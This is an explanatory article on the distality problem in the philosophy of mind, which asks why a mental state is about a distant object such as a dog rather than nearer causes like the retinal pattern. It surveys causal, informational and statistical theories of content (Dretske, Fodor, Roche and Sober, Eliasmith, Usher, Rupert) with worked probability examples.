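# The distality problem: why a mental state or network feature is about distant objects and not nearer causes

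## Why causes along a chain compete to be what a state is about

The distality problem in the philosophy of mind faces anyone who tries to explain what a mental state is about by looking at what causes it. Suppose a person looks out of a window and sees a dog in the yard. Light reflects off the dog, enters the eye and produces a pattern of stimulation on the retina. That pattern sets off activity in the early visual areas of the brain, which produces a further state, R, that the person would report by saying that there is a dog out there. R is about the dog, not the light or the retina, which most people never think about when they see a dog. Yet the light, the retinal pattern and the early neural activity also cause R, and they are nearer to it than the dog is. The problem is to explain why R is about the dog and not about one of these nearer causes.

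Hearing raises the same question. When a dog barks, the candidates for what the hearer's mental state is about include the dog, the sound, the vibration of the eardrum and the motion of the stapes, a small bone in the ear (*Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

### Content and information

A state's content is what it represents, and this determines what must be true for the state to be accurate. Whether a belief that today is sunny is true, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, depends partly on the weather and partly on the belief being that today is sunny rather than, say, hot. A state misrepresents when it occurs and what it represents is not the case. For example, when a fox at dusk sets off R, the person wrongly believes that there is a dog in the yard.

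We can call this an error only if we distinguish R as a type of state, which can recur for years, from its individual occurrences (philosophers call them "tokens"), each of which has its own causes. The fox causes one occurrence, but the content belongs to the type and has to come from something other than that fox.

Carrying information is a weaker relation than representing. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, gives the general idea: one fact carries the information that another obtains if it guarantees the other or makes it probable. An alcohol column 3.5 centimetres high in a thermometer carries the information that the air is at 10°C. Fred Dretske, whose 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* built a theory of mind on this relation, demanded a full guarantee. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it this way. A signal r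 carries the information that s is F if and only if

Pr(s is F | r, k) = 1, while Pr(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the source. Nothing can carry false information in this sense: if there was no dog, no state carried the information that there was one. Beliefs can be false, so their content can't simply be the information they carry. Dretske hoped to build content out of information all the same, because information is an objective relation that was in the world before there were minds.

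Information also passes along chains. Dretske's "xerox principle" is that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. The sound reaching a listener carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, so the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. This was one of Dretske's reasons for requiring a probability of 1. With a threshold of 0.9, two links could each meet the threshold at 0.91 while the probability across both was only about 0.83, so C would not carry the information that A. An account of perception seems to need some such principle, since the dog affects the brain only through intermediaries. But the principle also means that R carries information about a great deal besides the dog.

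### The crude causal theory

In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson introduces the problem through what the philosopher Jerry Fodor in 1987 called the crude causal theory, according to which a type of state is about whatever reliably causes it. Nobody accepts this theory, as Garson says, but more refined theories have the same problem.

To apply this test to R, we can assume for simplicity that dogs produce R through only one type of retinal pattern, although some answers to the distality problem depend on dropping that assumption. Every link in the chain then passes the test, because dogs reliably cause R, and so do the light they reflect, the retinal pattern and the early visual activity. Requiring greater reliability makes the problem worse, since a dog behind the shed or in the dark doesn't cause R, while the retinal pattern almost always does.

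The philosopher Dennis Stampe first proposed counting only causes that operate in normal conditions. This excludes some unwanted causes of R, such as a dose of LSD, an electrode in the brain or a fox in thick fog, but not the intermediaries between the dog and R. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even a dog in good light at a sensible distance causes R by way of the retina.

Appealing to information instead of causation doesn't solve the problem. A car's fuel gauge, in Ryder's example, carries information about both the level in the tank and the current in its lead wire. More generally, Strawson argues in *Real Intentionality v.2* that if E carries information about D, D about C, and so on back to A, then E carries information about everything from A to D. If carrying information were enough for being about something, nearly every event in the universe would be about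 something, and each would be about far too many things. Strawson concludes that only conscious experience can pick out one link, since a person's experience of a glass includes taking it to be an experience of the glass. Philosophers who want to explain content without starting from experience need another explanation of why a state isn't about everything it carries information about.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

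Foxes sometimes cause R too, so a theory of content has to explain why R means "dog", which makes the response to a fox an error, rather than "dog or fox", which makes it correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and its best-known statement is Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). If 95 of every 100 occurrences of R come from dogs and 5 from foxes, the probability of a dog given R is 0.95, and the probability of a dog or a fox is 1. If a state means whatever it correlates with best, then R means "dog or fox". The same reasoning adds every further source of error to the meaning of R, until no occurrence of R counts as an error.

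On a given evening, either the fox or the dog causes R, but not both. But the dog and the retinal pattern are both present on the same occasion, and the dog causes the pattern. Ryder reports that this is why the philosopher Pierre Jacob prefers to call the distality problem a "conjunction problem."

Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, separate the two questions with a diagram. With the dog filled in, and with an open gate as the reason the dog is in the yard, it looks like this:

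```
          dog or fox in the yard
                     ⇑
open gate  →  dog in the yard  →  retinal pattern  →  R occurs
```

The horizontal arrows stand for causation, and the upward arrow stands for logical entailment. For example, "there is a dog in the yard" entails "there is a dog or a fox in the yard". The disjunction problem is to explain why R's content is not the weaker claim directly above, which concerns the same moment. The distality problem is to explain why that content is not something earlier or later on the horizontal line. A theory that solves one problem may not solve the other, and Roche and Sober prove that no theory in a large family of purely statistical theories can solve both.

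Some candidates lie on neither of the drawn axes because they are both nearer than the dog and disjunctive. For example, if many retinal patterns lead to R, then R could be about the disjunction of them all, "this pattern or that pattern or that one". A theorist who has ruled out each pattern individually has not yet ruled out the disjunction.

A further question is which property R attributes to its object. Even if R is about the animal in the yard, it could represent the animal as a dog, as a mammal, or as a furry thing of a certain size. Garson calls this the "vertical" problem and the distality problem the "horizontal" one. (The label can be confusing, because Roche and Sober's vertical arrow stands for disjunction.) The dispute over whether a toad's visual state means "worm" or "small long moving thing" is vertical, because both sides agree that the state is about the object in front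 of the toad and disagree about what it represents that object as. Information doesn't settle this question either. In Ryder's example of what he calls the specificity problem, a state that carries the information that something is a tuba also carries the information that it is a brass instrument, but a person can recognise a tuba without knowing what a brass instrument is.

### Too near and too far

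Most of the literature is about theories that pick a cause too close to the state, such as something on the retina or the eardrum. A theory can also pick a cause that is too distant, such as whatever brought a dog into the yard when the state is about the dog. Dretske raised both problems in his 1981 book with the example of a visitor at the door. He asked why someone indoors hears the bell rather than the button that makes it ring or the membrane vibrating in the ear. The blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* reproduces his treatment at length.

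Dretske imagined a short circuit in the doorbell's wires that makes the bell ring from time to time with nobody at the door. The listener's experience then still carries information about the bell, but no longer about the button. So its information about the button, unlike its information about the bell, depended on the connection between button and bell. Dretske took this difference to explain why we hear the bell and not the button.

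The same test can be applied one step further in. If the connection between the bell and the eardrum is broken, the experience still carries information about the eardrum but none about the bell. By the same reasoning, the listener hears the eardrum. Dretske saw this, conceded that the test could not explain why we hear bells and not membranes, and looked for another explanation. Any principle that moves content inward from the button to the bell faces the same difficulty, because it needs a reason to stop at the bell. Not everyone counts cases like the button, where the competing cause lies beyond the object, as part of the distality problem, and Garson assigns one much-discussed group of them to the vertical problem.

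Theories can also fail by leaving content open or by settling it in the wrong place. The crude causal theory allows every link in the chain, so R is about both the dog and the retinal pattern, or about neither in particular. It needs a further condition to exclude some of the links. A theory on which R is about the cause with the tightest statistical connection to it does exclude some, but the cause it selects is probably a neural event just before R. This makes R's content determinate but places it at the wrong link. Adding conditions that exclude more links won't help, since the theory has already excluded the dog.

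Whether R is true can depend on which of these causes it is about. Suppose a neighbour puts a papier-mâché dog in the yard, and it produces the usual retinal pattern and then R. If R's content is that there is a dog, this occurrence of R is false, but if its content is that a certain retinal pattern is present, it is true. If the content is indeterminate between the two, there is no fact about whether the person has made a mistake. Both contents are true whenever a real dog causes R in the ordinary way, so a theorist who looks only at successful perception cannot tell which one R has.

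### Where the problem comes from and what it is called

Roche and Sober trace the problem back at least to David Armstrong's work of 1968 and Dretske's 1981 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a 1977 paper by Stampe as the start of the modern causal theories. Stampe asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin Trudy. The twins look the same, so resemblance can't decide it, and the answer has to be that Judy, not Trudy, played the right sort of part in producing the photograph. But the light and the lens played a part too, and the distality problem is in effect the problem of saying what counts as the right sort of part.

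The problem has several names. Roche and Sober call it the "distality problem", and Garson uses both that name and "the problem of distal content". Ryder gives "chain problem" and "transitivity problem" as alternatives. Strawson calls it the "stopping problem", because he asks what allows one to stop at a particular point when tracing the chain of causes back.

### What an answer has to deliver

An answer must make R about the dog. It shouldn't always favour distant causes, though, because a theory should allow an eye doctor to have beliefs about retinas. Roche and Sober object only to theories on which beliefs are never about the external world. They also describe an easier problem, the "solipsism problem", which a theory solves if it allows beliefs about anything outside the believer's own mind. A theory on which R is about the retina would solve that problem, but to solve the distality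 problem, a theory must also allow beliefs about things outside the believer's body.

Ryder argues that ordinary judgements about content should carry this much weight. Ryder's reason is that a theory that implies we are usually radically mistaken about what our own states are about is probably a theory of something other than content, unless it convincingly explains so large an error.

A theory of content must also leave room for misrepresentation. Roche and Sober can accept that some types of belief are never false, but they reject any theory on which no belief could be false. This is a reason to treat the distality and disjunction problems together, because a theorist can pick out the right link in the causal chain in a way that makes error impossible.

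Finally, the answer can't presuppose meaning. Fodor requires it to take the form "'R represents S' is true if and only if C", where C is worded without terms for meaning, reference, intention or the like. The fuel gauge is about fuel, and not another link in the causal chain, because the driver reads it as showing fuel. Nobody reads R in this way, and if somebody did, their reading would itself be a state whose content needed explaining.

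A theorist might make the assumption less openly, by proposing that R is about whatever causes it when conditions for perceiving are good. But good conditions for recognising a tuba include plenty of light, while those for recognising a star include darkness. So, as Ryder observes, we seem to need to know what R is about before we can say which conditions are good.

Keeping semantic terms out of C is not enough either, as Cummins (1989) shows in *Covariance II*. Suppose a cat once caused someone's cat-state, and we call the mechanism responsible M without asking how it works. We could then say that the state represents cats because M would produce it from a cat in similar circumstances. This account uses no semantic terms, but it explains nothing about representation. A condition that selects the dog only because its author already knew to look for the dog would fail in the same way.

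## Theories that use statistical dependence alone

Dretske required a state to fully guarantee the presence of what it is about. This left no room for error, and it ruled out nearly everything that happens in a brain. Eliasmith (2005) points out in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems* that the probabilities experimenters measure are never exactly 1. A lower threshold would allow errors, but Roche and Sober ask why it should be 0.95 and not 0.949. From about 1999, several theorists did without a threshold and proposed that a state is about whichever candidate it depends on most.

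### Content as the strongest dependence

These theories use two probabilities that are easy to mix up. The forward probability, Pr(R | dog), is the chance that R occurs given that there is a dog. The backward probability, Pr(dog | R), is the chance that there is a dog given that R occurs. If R occurs in half of all encounters with dogs and at no other time, the forward probability is 0.5 and the backward probability is 1.

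Robert Rupert's theory of 1999 uses only the forward probability and covers only states that represent natural kinds, such as animal species. R is about dogs, on this view, if dogs are more likely to cause R than members of any other kind are. In Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it. Usher's measure is mutual information, which in the simplest case depends on how much one event raises the probability of another. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, reduce Usher's account to two inequalities. A state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if and only if, for every j other than i,

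Pr(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > Pr(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) and Pr(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > Pr(Sᵢ | Rⱼ).

The forward inequality compares things in the world, and holds for R if dogs make R more likely than wolves or fat cats do. The backward inequality compares states of the same perceiver. Suppose the person also has a state that responds to mammals in general. Dogs may set it off as reliably as any other mammal, but a dog is more probable given R than given the mammal-state, so only R represents dogs. Sebastián and Artiga use the same pair of inequalities in *Information and Metacognition*, and the philosopher Rosa Cao objects in a published comment that Usher meant them as separate definitions of two kinds of content. This matters little for the distality problem, because the backward inequality never compares the dog with the retinal pattern and so can't settle which of them R represents.

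Eliasmith's theory uses the whole joint distribution of stimuli and neural responses. In *Neurosemantics and Categories*, Eliasmith (2005) first proposes that a state refers to the set of causes with which it has the highest statistical dependence across all stimulus conditions, then amends this definition. Limiting reference to causes excludes coincidences, such as the dependence between a clock striking twelve in Ottawa and Eliasmith going to lunch in Montreal.

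Comparing candidate contents makes error possible. Suppose dogs cause R in 80 per cent of encounters and foxes in 10 per cent. Then R is about dogs, and a person who responds to a fox with R has made a mistake. The content "dog or fox" doesn't have a higher forward probability than "dog", because its forward probability is an average of 0.8 and 0.1, weighted by how common the two animals are, which can't exceed 0.8. By contrast, adding foxes to the content can only raise its backward probability, which is how the disjunction problem arose.

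The theories don't allow every kind of error, though. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of the drone fly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. If bees and drone flies each set off a predator's alarm state in 60 per cent of encounters, the forward probabilities are equal, so on these theories the state can't mean "bee". Yet the predator's avoidance makes sense only if the state means "bee" or something similar, because drone flies are good to eat.

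Another argument for these theories is that they resemble what neuroscientists do. Since David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments on the cat's visual cortex around 1960, researchers have typically placed an electrode by a neuron, shown the animal a range of stimuli and taken the neuron to represent whatever makes it fire most. Researchers use much the same method when they label a feature of an artificial network by the inputs that activate it most. Eliasmith thinks this method is incomplete because it yields only the forward probability, which is useful to an observer who already knows the stimulus, whereas the animal has to infer the stimulus from the neural response.

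Predicting a neuron's response from a stimulus can reveal a quite different relationship from estimating the stimulus from the response. Robert de Ruyter van Steveninck and William Bialek recorded from a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly, about four synapses from the light receptors. The neuron's average response was a strongly curved function of velocity, but the best estimate of velocity was a nearly linear function of the response. Eliasmith therefore wants to measure the full joint distribution of stimuli and responses, and says this would let researchers discover what a neuron represents instead of stipulating it.

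### A chain with three links

This works well when the candidates for what R represents are dogs, wolves and foxes, but much less well when they are a dog and the retinal pattern it produces. In the following chain, which uses invented numbers, X is the presence of a dog, P is the retinal pattern and B is the occurrence of R.

```
X (dog)  →  P (retinal pattern)  →  B (R occurs)

Pr(X) = 0.2
Pr(P | X) = 0.9       Pr(P | not-X) = 0.05
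Pr(B | P) = 0.95      Pr(B | not-P) = 0.02
```

The dog affects R only by way of the retina. So once we know whether the pattern is present, learning whether there is a dog makes no difference to the probability of R. In other words, P screens off X from B. This lets us work out the forward probability for the dog by adding up the two ways in which R can occur when a dog is there:

Pr(B | X) = (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.02) = 0.857.

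The forward probability for the retinal pattern is 0.95, so the pattern wins. For the backward probabilities we first need to know how common the pattern and R are:

Pr(P) = (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.22

Pr(B) = (0.22 × 0.95) + (0.78 × 0.02) = 0.2246

Pr(X | B) = (0.2 × 0.857) / 0.2246 ≈ 0.76

Pr(P | B) = (0.22 × 0.95) / 0.2246 ≈ 0.93.

The pattern wins again.

The forward result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Because of screening off, Pr(B | X) is always an average of Pr(B | P) and Pr(B | not-P), weighted by how often the dog produces the pattern. If the pattern makes R more likely, this average is lower than Pr(B | P), unless dogs always produce the pattern, in which case the two are equal. Averaging prevents "dog" from scoring higher than the pattern, just as it prevented "dog or fox" from scoring higher than "dog".

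Information theory has a more general result, the data-processing inequality. If X affects B only through P, then the mutual information between X and B is at most equal to that between P and B. Mutual information is an average over all the possibilities, including those in which there is no dog or no R. In the example, R's mutual information is about 0.37 bits with the dog and 0.60 bits with the pattern. The first figure could at most equal the second, because processing can lose information about the dog but can't add any. The inequality also applies at every later step, so R has at least as much mutual information with an early visual state as with the retinal pattern, and at least as much with a neural event just before R as with the early visual state.

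### Roche and Sober's results

Roche and Sober asked how far this trouble extends among theories that take only probabilities and a list of candidate causes as input. They gave each theory two very easy tests. A theory passes the distality test if it selects the dog under at least one assignment of probabilities to the chain from open gate to dog to retinal pattern to R, where each cause raises the probability of its effects and each link screens off the earlier links from the later ones. It passes the disjunction test if it selects "dog" over "fox" and "dog or fox" under at least one assignment where the two animals never appear together and each sometimes accompanies R. A theory that fails either test gives the wrong answer under every assignment that meets that test's conditions. Roche and Sober stress that passing proves little, because the assignment may be nothing like the actual world.

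They began with eight theories, two of which are equivalent because probability-raising is symmetrical. That leaves seven:

| R is about X if and only if ... | Disjunction test | Distality test |
|---|---|---|
| the probability of X given B is 1 | fails | fails |
| the probability of B given X is 1 | passes | fails |
| X and B raise each other's probability | passes | fails |
| X has a higher probability given B than any rival has | fails | passes |
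| B has a higher probability given X than given any rival | passes | fails |
| B raises the probability of X by more than that of any rival | passes | fails |
| X raises the probability of B by more than any rival does | passes | fails |

(The last theory is really the same as the one that picks the highest probability of B. It subtracts Pr(B) from every candidate's score, which can't change their order. Roche and Sober count the two separately, but nothing in their result depends on this.)

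Most of the failures on distality follow from the reasoning about averages, but the theory about mutual probability-raising fails for a different reason. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that misrepresentation is obviously possible if content is just positive correlation. But the gate, the dog and the retinal pattern all correlate positively with R, so the theory doesn't single out one of them as R's content.

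No theory in the table passes both the disjunction test and the distality test, so Roche and Sober combined the seven conditions in every possible way, with "and" (120 theories) and with "or" (another 120). None of the 240 passes both tests. A theory built with "and" rejects whatever any of its conditions rejects. If it includes the highest-backward-probability condition, it always rejects "dog" in favour of "dog or fox". If it includes any of the last three conditions in the table, or requires that Pr(B | X) be 1, it always rejects the dog as a link in the chain. A theory built with "or" accepts whatever any of its conditions accepts, including "dog or fox" or the retinal pattern. The few combinations that this reasoning doesn't cover also fail.

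### The exception

According to the theory that passes the distality test, R is about whatever is most probable given R. Roche and Sober show this with a model in which the probability given R is 0.676 for the dog, 0.637 for the open gate and 0.632 for the retinal pattern.

Given R, a dog is more probable than the pattern if R occurs more often with a dog but no pattern than with the pattern but no dog. Cases where R occurs with both count equally for each, so they don't affect the comparison. In the three-link example, R occurs with a dog but no pattern with probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and with the pattern but no dog with probability 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.038, which is 95 times as high. Roche and Sober's model reverses the order by making the pattern impossible without a dog. If we make the same change in the three-link example, lowering Pr(P | not-X) from 0.05 to 0, the probability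 given R is 0.915 for the dog and 0.912 for the pattern.

In these models, the theory selects the dog as the content because nothing else looks like a dog. If there were also foxes at dusk and papier-mâché dogs, it would usually select the pattern instead. Even where it selects the dog, the theory fails the disjunction test, because it compares backward probabilities and so favours "dog or fox" over "dog".

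### Other measures of dependence

Philosophers often use "correlation" loosely for a high conditional probability, but statisticians' correlation coefficient can be negative even when that probability is high. For instance, if something has a probability of 0.999 in general and 0.990 given R, R is evidence against it. A theory on which R is about whatever has the highest correlation coefficient with R passes the disjunction test, but Roche and Sober prove that it fails on distality. In a chain of yes-or-no events like the three-link example, the coefficients multiply, so 0.82 between dog and pattern and 0.92 between pattern and R give 0.76 between dog and R. Since no coefficient exceeds 1, adding a link can't strengthen the correlation.

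Mutual information does not solve the problem either. Some philosophers use the term for the logarithm of Pr(X | B)/Pr(X), which ranks candidates in the same order as the forward probability does. Roche and Sober constructed a two-step theory that uses the average of this logarithm. The theory first uses the average to select a question, such as whether there is a dog or whether a certain retinal pattern is present, and then uses the logarithm itself to select an answer. It fails at the first step because of the data-processing inequality.

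Roche and Sober found one measure that passes both tests. It scores each candidate by Pr(X | B)² − Pr(X)². In the model with the open gate, the scores are 0.393 for the dog, 0.377 for the retinal pattern and 0.277 for the gate. They don't recommend the measure, since nobody has a reason to square the probabilities rather than cube them. The model in which it passes the disjunction test is also very odd, because a fox makes R less likely and R occurs almost every time the yard contains neither animal.

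Roche and Sober then strengthened the disjunction test by requiring that dogs and foxes each raise the probability of R, as they surely do in the original story. The squared measure now fails under every assignment of probabilities. Because the two animals never appear together, the probability of "dog or fox" is the sum of their separate probabilities. Squaring that sum gives the dog's score plus the fox's score plus a further term, and all three are positive, so "dog or fox" always scores higher than "dog". The stronger test also defeats two theories that passed the easier one. If R raises the probability of both animals, it raises the probability of "dog or fox" by the sum of the two increases, so "dog" can't come first. And the theory that requires only probability-raising now accepts "dog", "fox" and "dog or fox". Roche and Sober still think purely probabilistic theories are worth pursuing,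 since they have examined only a small part of the possible measures.

### Restricting the candidates

Artiga and Sebastián had raised the distality objection with an example from neuroscience. Most researchers think that the fusiform face area, a region of the brain, represents faces. Suppose that a network there fires strongly when a face is present, and that a face is the most probable object when it fires. Some structures in the thalamus, an earlier stage of visual processing, are also active whenever the person sees a face, and the network will normally depend on them more than on faces. On these theories, the network would then represent activity in the thalamus. Even if a theorist could exclude brain states, the network would probably depend more on face-looking things than on faces. Artiga and Sebastián asserted these statistical claims without proving them, and Roche and Sober's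 results prove them for the case in which the nearer state screens off the face.

Eliasmith had already seen this difficulty, and called it a kind of solipsism. He answered that a theory of representation concerns the relation between a system and things outside it, so we should look for the strongest dependence only outside the system. In the final version of his theory, the referent must be a cause that "does not fall under the computational description", which is the account of how neurons encode and transform signals.

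Artiga and Sebastián make three objections to this restriction. First, many theorists define computations as operations on representations, so we would need to know which states are representations, and what they represent, before we could say which causes to exclude. Second, the restriction excludes too much, because some brain states represent other brain states. A person can believe that she is seeing red, and on some theories of consciousness every conscious experience depends on a representation of another mental state. A definition of "represents" shouldn't rule out those theories in advance. Third, the restriction excludes too little, because it doesn't exclude light, which is outside the brain.

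The charge of circularity seems the easiest to answer, because Eliasmith identifies the system with the complete nervous system, which an anatomist can mark out without knowing what any of it represents. The objection about light is harder to answer. If P in the three-link example stands for the pattern of light arriving at the eye, every number stays the same and the light scores higher than the dog. Moving the boundary outward to exclude the light as well would need a justification beyond the statistics.

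Usher and Rupert restrict the candidates in other ways. Dan Ryder, in another comment on Sebastián and Artiga's paper, notes that Usher admits only objects, which rules out a glimpse of a dog in the dark. He objects that people also represent categories that are not natural, such as furniture, and that a theory of content should explain why we represent the categories we do instead of listing them at the start. Artiga and Sebastián argue that Rupert's restriction to natural kinds faces a dilemma. If photons and types of neural state are natural kinds, they remain candidates for what the mental state represents, alongside the dog. If they are not, Rupert's theory implies that nobody can represent them, although physicists and neuroscientists do. Rupert probably faces the first problem, because he counts as a natural kind any kind that is useful to a successful science.

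Cao defends the statistical theories differently. Vision scientists describe high-level states that stay the same while lighting, distance and viewing angle change. Many different earlier states can therefore lead to the same later state, which may correlate better with the object than with any one of them. Dretske's own answer to the problem is similar. But having many routes lowers only the backward probability of each earlier state. Rupert's theory and Usher's forward inequality compare forward probabilities, which can remain high because each earlier state can still produce the later one almost without fail when it occurs. Sebastián and Artiga reply that, in any case, the later state will correlate better with the disjunction of all the earlier states than with the object.

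Sebastián and Artiga had argued that a state responding to red moving objects would represent an earlier state that responds to motion. Ryder pointed out that most moving things may not be red, in which case the earlier state often occurs without the later one. Sebastián and Artiga accepted his correction, which is to compare the red moving object with two earlier states taken together, one responding to motion and the other to colour.

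Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, use statistics more modestly, to ask what counts as evidence that a state has a certain content rather than what gives it that content. They apply the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data. A model's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the existing data, once fitted to them, minus its number of adjustable parameters. Suppose that in one model, flies cause a certain state in a frog. This model has one parameter and gives the data a probability of 0.1. In a second model, ten retinal states cause the frog's state, each with its own strength. This model has ten parameters and gives the data a probability of 0.9. The fly model scores higher (−3.303 against −10.105), so it should predict new data better even though it fits the existing data worse.

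The result depends on giving each of the ten retinal states its own strength. If all ten have the same strength, the retinal model needs only one parameter, and with the same fit it gets the better score, −1.105. Roche and Sober think unequal strengths are more realistic. Even so, scientists use the criterion to choose a hypothesis for prediction, and the frog's state could be about flies whether or not the hypothesis about flies is the simpler one.

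Artiga and Sebastián suggest that a state may have the function of representing something distant even though it correlates better with something near. They recognize that the function would then determine the content, and statistical dependence would contribute little. Usher, in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that a theory can account for misrepresentation without functions, using statistical relations and how well an animal sorts things into categories. That would help with the fox, but in the chain from the dog to R, the retinal pattern would still be a stronger candidate than the dog for what R represents.

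## Dretske's argument from several routes to one state

A dog can produce R through many retinal patterns, not just the single one in the three-link chain. The dog can stand side-on or face-on, near or far, in sunlight or under a lamp. Each arrangement puts a different pattern on the retina, but the person sees a dog every time. Dretske based his answer to the distality problem on this fact in his 1981 book and, with additions, in his 1986 essay "Misrepresentation".

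### Primary representation and constancy

Dretske's short-circuited doorbell illustrates his distinction between primary and secondary representation. According to *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, a state represents B primarily and A secondarily if its information about A depends on the connection between A and B, but its information about B does not. The listener's experience represents the bell primarily and the button secondarily, because breaking the wires destroys only the information about the button. In another passage the paper quotes, the button is rusty and squeaks loudly whenever anyone presses it. The listener could then get information about the button whether or not it was wired to the bell, so the experience would represent the button primarily too. Dretske points out that in that case we would also say that the listener hears the button.

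The eardrum was a problem because the bell seemed to stand to the eardrum as the button stands to the bell. Dretske's reply uses constancy mechanisms, the processes that keep an experience much the same while the stimulation varies. A plate looks about the same size as someone carries it across the room, although its image on the retina shrinks. We can set out the argument in steps:

1. A state represents something, primarily or secondarily, only if it carries information about it, and for Dretske this requires that the state guarantee it.
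2. Many different stimulations can lead to the same experience of an object.
3. So the experience doesn't guarantee that any particular one of them occurred, and carries no information about any particular one.
4. In normal conditions the experience does guarantee that the object has the property in question.
5. The information about the object therefore can't be secondary to information about some particular stimulation, because the experience carries no such information.

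The smallest case has two retinal patterns. Suppose that only a dog ever produces either one, that R occurs exactly when one of them is present, and that each is present on half of those occasions. Given R, the probability of a dog is 1 and the probability of each pattern is 0.5. So R carries the information that there is a dog, but not the information that the first pattern is present, nor the information that the second is.

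Dretske makes a similar point about beliefs. Someone who believes that Elmer died may have read it in the newspaper, heard it from a friend or watched it happen, and we can't tell which from the belief alone. By contrast, a voltage can move a voltmeter's pointer only by way of a current, the magnetic field it induces and the resulting turning force, so the pointer's position also carries information about all of these. Dretske concludes that this is why voltmeters don't have beliefs.

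The argument also explains why it can be useful to describe the distant object. In the précis of his book, Dretske says that indefinitely many sensory inputs can produce the same cognitive outcome without sharing any physical property of their own. To state what regularly causes that outcome, a psychologist has to mention what the inputs carry information about, because they have nothing else in common.

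### What two routes do to the numbers

Few states guarantee anything in Dretske's strict sense, so the following version of the chain tests the argument with ordinary probabilities. P1 is the retinal pattern of a dog seen from the side, and P2 is the pattern of a dog seen from the front. The two never occur together.

```
               ↗  P1 (side view)   ↘
X (dog)                               B (R occurs)
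               ↘  P2 (front view)  ↗

Pr(X) = 0.2
Pr(P1 | X) = Pr(P2 | X) = 0.45
Pr(P1 | not-X) = Pr(P2 | not-X) = 0.025
Pr(B | P1) = Pr(B | P2) = 0.95       Pr(B | neither) = 0.02
```

The old pattern P is now "P1 or P2", and its probabilities are what they were before (0.9 with a dog and 0.05 without). Each half of it has a probability of (0.2 × 0.45) + (0.8 × 0.025) = 0.11, so

Pr(P1 | B) = (0.11 × 0.95) / 0.2246 ≈ 0.47.

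| Candidate | Its probability given R | Probability of R given it | Mutual information with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| side-view pattern | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.23 bits |
| dog | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.37 bits |
| either pattern | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.60 bits |

The dog now does better than each single pattern on two of the three measures. The data-processing inequality ruled this out when there was one route, but it doesn't apply to P1 alone, because P1 doesn't screen off the dog from R. Even when the side-view pattern is absent, a dog makes R more likely, since the person may be seeing it from the front.

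The forward probability still favours the side-view pattern over the dog, however many other routes there are.

Even on the backward measure, the dog is more probable given R than any single route only if the cases are divided fairly evenly among the routes. If the side view made up 90 per cent of the cases, its probability given R would be 0.84, which is higher than the dog's. Dretske's strict definition avoids this result, because even a rare second route prevents R from guaranteeing the first.

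The bottom row of the table is a more serious problem for Dretske, because R is better evidence for "one pattern or the other" than for a dog. In the idealised case, where only dogs produce the patterns, both candidates have a probability of 1.

David Armstrong raised the issue of proximal stimuli in a commentary published with Dretske's précis in 1983. In the discussion below *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, Ryder grants that the object is a better choice than one particular pattern of stimulation as what the state is about. But he sees no reason to choose the object over the disjunction of all the patterns.

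A state can carry the information that one of several conditions holds without carrying the information which one it is. Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, gives the example of a device that tells a learner driver when to change gear. Its speedometer registers any of 100 speeds, from 0 to 99 miles per hour, and a converter turns the reading into one of four tones. The third tone sounds when the speed is anywhere from 25 to 49. At 43 miles per hour, the tone doesn't carry the information that the speed is 43, only that it is 25 or 26 or 27, and so on up to 49. Dretske uses the device to explain classification, which requires a system to discard detail and treat different things as the same. Similarly, a state that discards the differences between retinal patterns might only be classifying those patterns.

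Dretske could rule that content is never disjunctive. Ryder objects that some concepts have disjunctive content, such as the concept of jade, which covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. He also doubts that there is a single objective line between disjunctive and non-disjunctive conditions.

### The bacterium with one sensor

By 1986 Dretske had added functions to his theory, mainly to make room for error. Feser (2010) explains the change with a faulty doorbell. Smoke means fire in the sense Dretske calls natural meaning. If a short circuit sets off the bell, its ringing doesn't mean in this sense that someone is at the door. People still take the ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that. Dretske calls this functional meaning. People gave the doorbell its function, and Dretske looked to the biological needs of organisms for functions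 that don't depend on anyone's intentions.

Dretske's test case was a kind of marine bacterium whose tiny internal magnets, called magnetosomes, line it up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this makes it swim downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would poison it. If an experimenter holds a bar magnet nearby that reverses the field around the bacterium, it swims up into the surface water and dies.

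This is misrepresentation if the magnetosomes have the function of indicating oxygen-poor water. But their function might instead be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly beside the bar magnet. Dretske found nothing in the bacterium to decide between these descriptions. According to Garson, he concluded that an organism with only one way of detecting something has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation".

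(The bacterium differs from the dog-watcher in one respect. Oxygen-poor water doesn't cause the magnetic field but merely lies in the direction in which the field points. The choice between geomagnetic north and the field at the bacterium's own position is closer to the distality problem.)

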